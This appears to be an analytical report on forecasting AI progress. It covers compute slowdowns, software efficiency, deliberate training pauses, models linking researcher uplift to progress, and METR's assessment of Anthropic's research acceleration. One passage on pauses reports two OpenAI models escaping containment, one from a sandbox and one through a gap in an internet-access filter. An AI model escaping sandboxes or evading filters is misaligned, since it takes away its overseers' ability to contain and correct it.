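The faster growth changes how much a later slowdown would delay the forecast dates. Suppose compute growth halves at the start of 2028 and horizon growth halves with it. The table starts from November 2026, with a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success and about five hours at 80%.

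| Milestone | Delay if doubling took 3.6 months before the slowdown | Delay if it took 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working month at 50% success | none | 5 months |
| Working month at 80% success | 5 months | 22 months |
| Working year at 50% success | 9 months | 30 months |

In each case, halving the growth rate delays the milestone by the time that was still left when the slowdown began. If growth fell to a quarter of its old rate instead, every delay would be three times as long. A working month at 80% success would then come five and a half years late at the old doubling time, which is close to the paper's seven-year delay, but only 15 months late at the new doubling time. Most of the paper's delay for this milestone therefore comes from the slow trend it started with.

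### If AI can do the research

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In their second equation, software improves only through experiment compute. The equation doesn't include researchers, so adding a million AI researchers wouldn't speed up software progress in the model. Whitfill and colleagues say the model is accurate only while compute is the bottleneck, or until such an explosion begins. The 2033 date therefore holds only if no explosion happens first.

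Another version of the model includes researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour makes little difference in this version, which includes only human staff, but adding AI labour to the same formula changes the result. If research compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the effective research workforce would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep horizons on their old path. If the workforce grew faster than that, horizon growth would speed up even during the compute slowdown. The formula assumes that extra labour can partly replace missing experiments, which people dispute.

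Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks that as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms, progress may speed up even if training runs don't get much bigger, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

### How much of the growth is software

Anthropic has already advanced the frontier with smaller training runs than outsiders had assumed. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

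Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are exceptions. Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that they could still have used more compute. These models matter most for a forecast of the frontier.

Kaplan also compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which also uses compute. The comparison therefore shows that capability depends on more than pretraining, but it doesn't show that the gains required no extra compute.

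Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that software efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so matching last year's model takes about a sixth of the compute. They also looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, a more direct method that they call "quite unreliable". The median gain was about tenfold a year, but individual comparisons ranged from twofold to 400-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Some estimates assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could cut the growth rate in one such estimate by as much as a factor of nine.

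The next table shows why the figure matters. It assumes that training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and horizons double every 3.6 months until compute stops growing, and that software keeps improving at the same rate afterwards.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Software's share of effective-compute growth | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (Epoch AI, low end) | 32% | 11 months |
| 3.5-fold (Whitfill and colleagues) | 46% | 7.8 months |
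| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 55% | 6.5 months |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI, best guess) | 61% | 5.9 months |
| 50-fold (Epoch AI, high end) | 73% | 4.9 months |

(The shares are on a logarithmic scale, because the two factors multiply.)

With a sixfold gain, freezing the size of training runs would greatly slow the growth of horizons, to roughly its pre-2025 pace, but would not come close to stopping it.

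Most of these estimates are hard to reconcile with the recent trend. If the exponent were still 0.45, effective compute would have to grow about 160-fold a year for time horizons to grow tenfold a year. Training compute would contribute a factor of 4.3, so software would have to improve nearly 40-fold a year. Software progress may have sped up that much, but it seems at least as likely that the exponent has risen, because reinforcement learning on long tasks may raise time horizons more than it raises other abilities.

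### Experiments need chips too

The table assumes that software keeps improving while training runs stay the same size. Companies would probably still need a growing supply of chips for experiments. In the model from Whitfill and colleagues, training compute and experiment compute each account for about half of horizon growth. If only training compute stopped growing, horizons would keep growing at about half their previous rate. If both stopped growing, horizon growth would gradually stop.

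So Kaplan's figures weaken the link between horizons and the size of training runs, but they don't refute a model based on total research compute. Final training runs use only a small part of that total, a tenth in one version of Whitfill and colleagues' forecast. McCandlish also says compute remains an important foundation of AI research.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains that some innovations take a huge number of operations to develop, because researchers have to train large models to test them. Others, such as better ways to split work across chips, take few operations but need many chips at once. A company with a fixed stock of chips could still develop the first kind by waiting longer for results, but it might not be able to test the second kind at all.

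Better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. That is far below sixfold, though the experiment left out reinforcement learning and everything companies keep secret. Better data also takes compute to produce, since companies use AI models to filter it and to write more of it.

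Some methods also save a larger share of compute as training runs grow. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured software progress comes from such methods, part of it would disappear once training runs stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the loss to be small, because companies probably compare new methods with fairly recent ones. In Davidson's invented example, a company measures a yearly gain of about 3.3-fold, which falls to 2.5-fold when it tests the new methods with the old amount of compute. Companies could settle the question by publishing their real figures.

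### Slowing down on purpose

A company can also choose to slow down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. A forecast of chip supply doesn't cover this, since a company with plenty of chips can still stop training.

OpenAI slowed development twice in 2026. In August, the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox (a closed test environment), as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk rules. The pause was to last two weeks and covered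 some of the company's reinforcement learning, according to the Axios report *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026).

The second pause followed another escape on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the filter meant to limit its internet access (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

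The pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if OpenAI made no progress during them, it lost less than a quarter of a doubling, given a doubling time of 3.6 months. The effect on METR's trend could be even smaller, because METR tracks the best public models from any company. The 2026 trend also already includes these pauses, so a forecaster who extends it assumes that interruptions of about this size will continue.

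A single pause delays every later milestone by the same amount, while a permanent rule can slow the rate of progress. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that requirement made a company wait two weeks twice a year, its progress would be about 8% slower, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 3.9 months.

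A cap on compute can cause a one-time delay or permanently slow growth. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company starts at 64%, so the cap would cut the compute it uses for this work to less than a quarter of its previous level. If the company's total compute kept growing 4.3-fold a year, the capped portion would return to that level after about a year. To slow growth permanently, regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

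The AI Futures Project forecast in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". OpenAI's 25 days surely don't count as substantial and an eight-month pause across the industry surely would, but readers have to guess about anything in between. A forecaster could remove most of the doubt by naming a threshold in advance, such as two months of lost training at the leading company. Outsiders would also need to know whether a company had crossed it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a start, since it reports how the company divides its compute.

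Suppose a forecaster says in November 2026 that a milestone will arrive in 12 months if nobody slows down. Companies then pause for eight months, and the milestone arrives in July 2028, after 20 months. That is eight months later than the forecast date, but the forecaster may have been exactly right about how much development was needed.

Subtracting the full length of a pause when scoring such forecasts can be too generous to the forecaster. Chips keep arriving and researchers keep thinking during a pause, so progress may be faster afterwards. If the eight-month pause delayed the milestone by only five months, it would have taken 15 months without the pause, and the forecast was three months too early.

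## How help for researchers becomes faster AI progress

If AI made every researcher at a company ten times as fast, overall progress would be only about 2.4 times as fast, under one common set of assumptions. Experiments would still have to wait for chips, and part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers would not speed up.

### From labour to capability

AI adds to labour, the amount of research work a company gets done. Labour and experiment compute together improve software efficiency. Software efficiency and training compute then determine how capable the next model is.

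Forecasters often describe software progress with a Cobb-Douglas function, economists' standard formula for output that needs more than one input:

rate of software progress ∝ L^a × C^(1−a)

L is labour and C is experiment compute. The rate is the percentage by which software efficiency grows in a given time. The exponent a is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means labour matters more relative to compute. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate. With a = 0.5, doubling labour alone multiplies the rate by only 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Doubling the rate at fixed compute takes four times the labour, because 4^0.5 = 2.

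Training compute comes in at the next stage. If s is software's share of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then

pace of progress = s × software speed-up + (1 − s)

With a = 0.5, ten times the labour makes software progress 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times as fast. If software accounts for two-thirds of progress, overall progress becomes 2/3 × 3.2 + 1/3 ≈ 2.4 times as fast.

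### How much labour it takes to double the pace

In November 2026, Cotra used this chain in reverse to infer the labour behind an observed pace. The pace came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put it at about double and attributed most of the gain to AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold for dramatic acceleration if AI could plausibly be the cause.

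In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that software would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. The formula gives the same range if software's share of progress is between two-thirds and a half. Cotra then widens the range to 2–3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour would have to increase by the square of the software speed-up, to four to nine times the old amount.

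Squaring magnifies any error in the measured pace. Mowshowitz gives METR's range for the pace as about 1.3 to 3. If AI caused the whole speed-up and software's share is two-thirds, a pace of 1.3 implies about twice the labour, and a pace of 3 implies 16 times as much.

Speeding up progress initially takes four to nine times as much labour, but keeping up the new speed takes more, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies kept software progress steady by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume in a rough calibration that research inputs tripled each year. At double speed, a company gets through two years' worth of ideas in one year, so its inputs have to triple twice in that year. If hiring and chip purchases continue to grow as before,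 AI has to supply the difference.

The table shows the labour uplift this would require if software progress jumped suddenly to a higher speed, with a = 0.5.

| Speed of software progress | At the start | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old rate | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 | 14 | 32 |
| 3 times | 9 | 27 | 81 |

Cotra's own estimate is an uplift of about ten after several months of faster progress, though substantially more or less is also plausible. That is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report. In the table, an uplift of ten fits software progress running at double speed for about five months. It looks low if software has been improving 2.5 times as fast for that long, though a gradual acceleration would have used up fewer ideas than a sudden one.

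### What a fourfold speed-up would yield

Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos model. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt doubted the gain was that large but calculated its effect on AI progress if it were real.

Greenblatt's best guess for the exponent a is 0.55, so four times the labour makes software progress 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take about 5.3 times the labour. The AI Futures Project's model has the same basic structure but different constants, and as he understands it, the figure there would be about eight times.

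He also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With the same fourfold uplift, an exponent of 0.3 would give a pace of 1.3, far short of Anthropic's threshold, and 0.7 would give 2.1, just above it.

In all these figures, "four times faster" refers to what Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration, which is how much faster everyone at the company would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, to make up for losing their AI. Cotra describes a tenfold version as putting every researcher in a time-warp bubble, where ten days go by for each day outside. Having ten times as many researchers (parallel labour acceleration) would help much less, since a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done per hour as one person. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched the speed-up by hiring, however many people it hired.

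Employees may mean something else when they report an uplift, such as how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This measure can greatly exaggerate the benefit. An engineer might spend an hour using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken a 40-hour week by hand. That is a 40-fold speed-up on the task, but the company gains little if nobody needed the dashboard.

This ambiguity may explain a large disagreement between Greenblatt and Anthropic. The company estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift it was observing, or about 40-fold. With Greenblatt's constants, a 40-fold serial uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. It would only double progress if a were lowered to about 0.25, a little below the range he considers plausible. But if the fourfold figure mostly reflected employees' general impressions,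 40-fold on the same scale could correspond to a much smaller serial uplift.

### Inferring uplift from code

Instead of asking employees how much faster they feel, you can look at how much they produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. In a METR note that July, Thomas Kwa used this figure to estimate labour uplift. He treats a researcher's output as a Cobb-Douglas combination of coding and everything else. If AI doesn't speed up the other work at all, then

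labour uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, so the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The estimate barely depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it makes up for very little, researchers would respond to faster coding by shifting their time to whatever was now holding them up. They would still produce eight times as much code only if coding had become perhaps 23 times faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If extra code is a good substitute, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and producing about four times as much code per hour would explain the same output. Kwa gets an uplift of roughly three in both cases. The agreement is partly luck, because the two effects cancel when code output has risen about 7.4-fold.

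The share of time researchers spend coding affects the uplift much more. Kwa keeps this share at 50% throughout, while acknowledging substantial uncertainty. The same formula would give an uplift of 1.9 if the share were 30%, and 4.3 if it were 70%.

Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In an early METR experiment, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83, and dividing by it lowers the increase in code to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the uplift is about two. But he doesn't think longer code can explain most of the recent growth. Output per person had already risen 2.5-fold by the end of 2025, when AI was probably writing most of the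 code, and it then more than tripled in two quarters.

People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a web page for monitoring long-running AI jobs, and to redo all of a project's statistics for a single check. Nate Rush, one of them, thinks these problems could reduce the eightfold increase to about 2.5 times as much useful code, which would lower the uplift to 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. It could be higher if AI also helps with other work. Speeding up everything except coding by 30% would raise his original estimate of 2.8 to 3.2.

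Anthropic said in April that its overall progress was well short of a doubling. An uplift above two is compatible with that statement, because in Greenblatt's model even an uplift of 2.8 makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

### Why the estimates differ

Kwa and Greenblatt both use an exponent of 0.55, but Kwa estimates that an uplift of about 3.5 doubles the speed of software progress, while Greenblatt estimates that doubling the speed of overall AI progress takes an uplift of 5.3. The second figure is higher because overall progress also depends on training compute. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, an uplift of 3.5 makes overall progress only about 1.7 times as fast.

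| Exponent a | Uplift needed if software is half of progress | If it is two-thirds | If it is all of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39 | 21 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6.3 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

Three changes raise Kwa's figure of 3.5 to Cotra's ten. Including training compute, with software at two-thirds of progress, raises it to 5.3. Lowering the exponent to 0.5 then raises it to 6.3. The remaining increase comes from accounting for the ideas that researchers have already used up, which Greenblatt deliberately leaves out. The coding share affects how much uplift Kwa infers from the code, but not how much uplift a doubling requires.

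The exponent is hard to measure directly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company spends its money efficiently, each input's exponent equals its share of research spending. Otherwise the company could progress faster by moving money between chips and staff. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a were a third, doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 16. But the exponent for a serial speed-up should be higher, because salaries buy more people, and making existing people faster is worth more than adding people.

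### If labour cannot replace experiments

In a Cobb-Douglas model, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the opposite possibility, that beyond some point research can't go any faster without more compute. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports Forethought's interviews with AI researchers about what would happen if research labour became abundant. Most of them named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so extra labour wouldn't speed up research enormously.

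*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a more general formula that allows for this. It adds a parameter, σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula is the same as Cobb-Douglas. The table gives labour and compute equal weight and keeps compute fixed.

| σ | Software speed-up from 10 times the labour | From unlimited labour | Labour needed for a speed-up of 2.5 |
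|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | no amount is enough |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 5 | 12 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 4.3 | no limit | 4.7 times |

If σ is 0.5 and software accounts for two-thirds of progress, even unlimited labour would raise the overall pace to just under 1.7 times its original level. We could therefore reject this version of the model if AI alone had doubled Anthropic's pace, but METR attributes only most of the speed-up to AI. If AI's contribution were enough to raise the pace to 1.5 times its original level, σ = 0.5 would still fit, with a sevenfold labour uplift.

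The direct evidence on σ is poor. Whitfill and Wu estimated it in two ways, and found labour and compute to be good substitutes by one estimate and poor substitutes by the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive, partly because it's unclear whether researchers need more experiment compute as training runs grow. Greenblatt thinks something close to Cobb-Douglas is more likely, at least for increases of less than 30-fold.

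AI may also help with only some kinds of software improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses chips at 50% of their potential. No amount of labour could more than double that figure. Early gains from AI could therefore be large where the work is easy to check, but then run out. Progress would then depend on the parts of the research that AI hasn't sped up.

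Companies could help settle these questions by randomly varying how much labour and compute their research teams get. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be more informative about a than about σ. With equal weights, doubling labour speeds up software progress by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, a difference that managers could easily miss. The gap is much wider for a tenfold increase, but managers have far less experience to base that answer on.

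## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

In 2026, estimates of how much AI speeds up a researcher's own work ranged from about 1.3 times to 12 times. With Greenblatt's constants in the labour-to-progress formula, a 1.3-times speedup makes overall AI progress about 10% faster, and a 12-times speedup makes it nearly three times as fast. The highest estimates come from asking people how much faster they feel, while trials and questions about trade-offs give much lower ones.

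### Trials

The most direct test is a randomized trial. In early 2025, METR ran one with experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI slowed the developers down by 20%, although the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster. Kwa (2026) attributes part of the slowdown to their inexperience with the tools, which would no longer apply to people at an AI company.

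METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, but by February 2026 it had concluded that the data were unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so a trial without them would underestimate how much it helps. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. And some developers ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't tell how long each task had taken them.

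The refusals are only weak evidence that AI had become useful by then, because the developers in the first trial had also thought their AI tools were helping when the tools were slowing them down.

METR's newest trial avoids the problem by giving every participant AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of working time to reduce the running time of a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

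This is the gain from one model to a later one, so the gain over having no AI could be larger. For example, if Opus 4.6 already makes people 1.5 times as fast at this task, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast. The gain on the rest of a researcher's job is probably smaller, because speeding up a script is a coding job with an instant score, and METR had found that models match or beat skilled people at that kind of work. The trial was also a pilot with a single task, so it is better evidence about whether the method works than about research in general.

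### Asking people

In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the measure. The median estimate for speed was a threefold increase. METR expected this difference because AI can greatly speed up tasks that have little value.

In one version of the value question, respondents estimated 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. March 2025 falls within the months when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. The two groups were different and value isn't the same as speed, but the comparison gives some reason to think that people's estimates run high. METR also gives reasons to doubt the size of the answers, including that its own staff gave lower ones.

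Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. In a company survey in March 2026, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output, according to Kwa. By October, staff answering informal Slack polls said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that people voted with emoji reactions and that METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Slack users can normally see their colleagues' reactions, and nobody has to vote, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

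METR had also criticized Anthropic's more formal surveys. Reviewing the company's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that a survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple also inflates the answer. Someone who would readily say "12 times as productive" might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive", although the two mean the same thing.

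### What companies count

AI companies' records of what their staff and models produce don't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

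Neither share directly measures how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking up any human time, and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.74). The true figure would be higher if Claude also helps with the work that people lead, and lower if supervising Claude takes up much of their time. The share of code is even harder to convert into a speed-up, because an engineer who no longer types code may spend the time reading it. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work rather than typing code themselves.

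OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measures this use by what it would cost at OpenAI's public prices. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that before June, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

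A day of work by an agent is not equivalent to a day of work by a researcher, however. People had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But they also had more computing power, as The Rundown AI points out, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents.

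In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) doubted that AI was accelerating research very much, based on OpenAI's later report from 18 November. Grendel1209 notes that OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools had risen about 900% since July and code per contributor was up about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If AI had made researchers several times as productive, you might expect them to run several times as many experiments.

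OpenAI's researchers might not be able to run more experiments if they don't have enough chips. AI would then have to help by making each experiment better, which a count of experiments can't detect. The flat count could also mean that most of the extra code does nothing for research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single measure tracks the automation of AI research perfectly, and recommends collecting many that can make up for each other's weaknesses. To interpret OpenAI's experiment count, for example, you would want to know how its researchers now divide their time and how much computing power each experiment uses.

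### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These figures describe work that goes into AI progress. In its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, METR tried to measure the progress itself and work out how much of it AI had caused.

METR's staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. The team took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. They saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, along with forecasts for a future model. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual data requests.

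Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The part of the evidence that outsiders can examine is Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
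|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, making nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

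The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to each other. Assuming wider gaps between the hardest tasks makes recent gains look bigger. Changing this assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The benchmarks are also close to saturation. The best models already get most of the tasks right, so fewer tasks are left to tell the newest models apart.

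METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggest, which would mean its earlier progress was faster than it looks and the acceleration is smaller. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models the better guide.

A slow period before October 2025 would also make the later growth look more impressive. The industry as a whole was not progressing slowly then, since Epoch AI's index had sped up by 90% in April 2024, near the start of that period. Anthropic's own progress could still have been slow, and METR lists this among the ways it might be wrong.

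#### How much of it was AI

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that coding an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got done, but that staff now test far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

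METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Even then, AI could not make very important contributions to model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

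The people who reached these conclusions had not expected them. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team did not foresee a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its result, though it doesn't make the index more precise.

#### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of what might hold research back. METR said readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

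METR's case also rests on unpublished evidence, which may be stronger than the AECI figures. Someone who trusts METR should give its estimate of a doubling more weight than those figures alone would justify. But METR also says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing the evidence might have widened the disagreement among outsiders.

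Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on it.

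METR disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

### What Anthropic had said in August

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR published a companion review that also drew on the private version, where, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup by a factor of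 1.97.

The public sentence was accurate, since a factor of 1.97 is less than two, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic therefore already knew much of what surprised outsiders in November, since its estimate of the speedup had been close to a doubling for at least three months.

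Anthropic's policy from July 2026 sets a threshold that requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In its stock-market filing, published the same week as METR's assessment, the company said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's central estimate supports that reading, because AI need only be a plausible cause of the doubling, and METR thinks it is the main one. But because the threshold is based on the fastest earlier rate, doubling the rate from March 2024 to October 2025 would not meet it if Anthropic had sustained faster progress in some earlier period.

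### Whether AI caused the speed-up

A single new family of models could explain part of the result. Among the models Anthropic has released, scores arguably jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 AECI points a year and then gained about 29, so a one-time jump would be worth about 14 points, or 11 months of progress at the old rate. Such a jump would bring every later milestone forward by only 11 months, while a lasting doubling of the pace would halve the remaining wait.

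METR could test this explanation because it had scores for models that Anthropic never released. It dated each one by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which put these models on the same timeline as the public ones. Including them raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the 1.7 in one of Anthropic's model reports, and Mowshowitz argues that a single jump no longer fits the data. METR says only that the newer models make a lasting change look more plausible.

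#### Extra computing power for experiments

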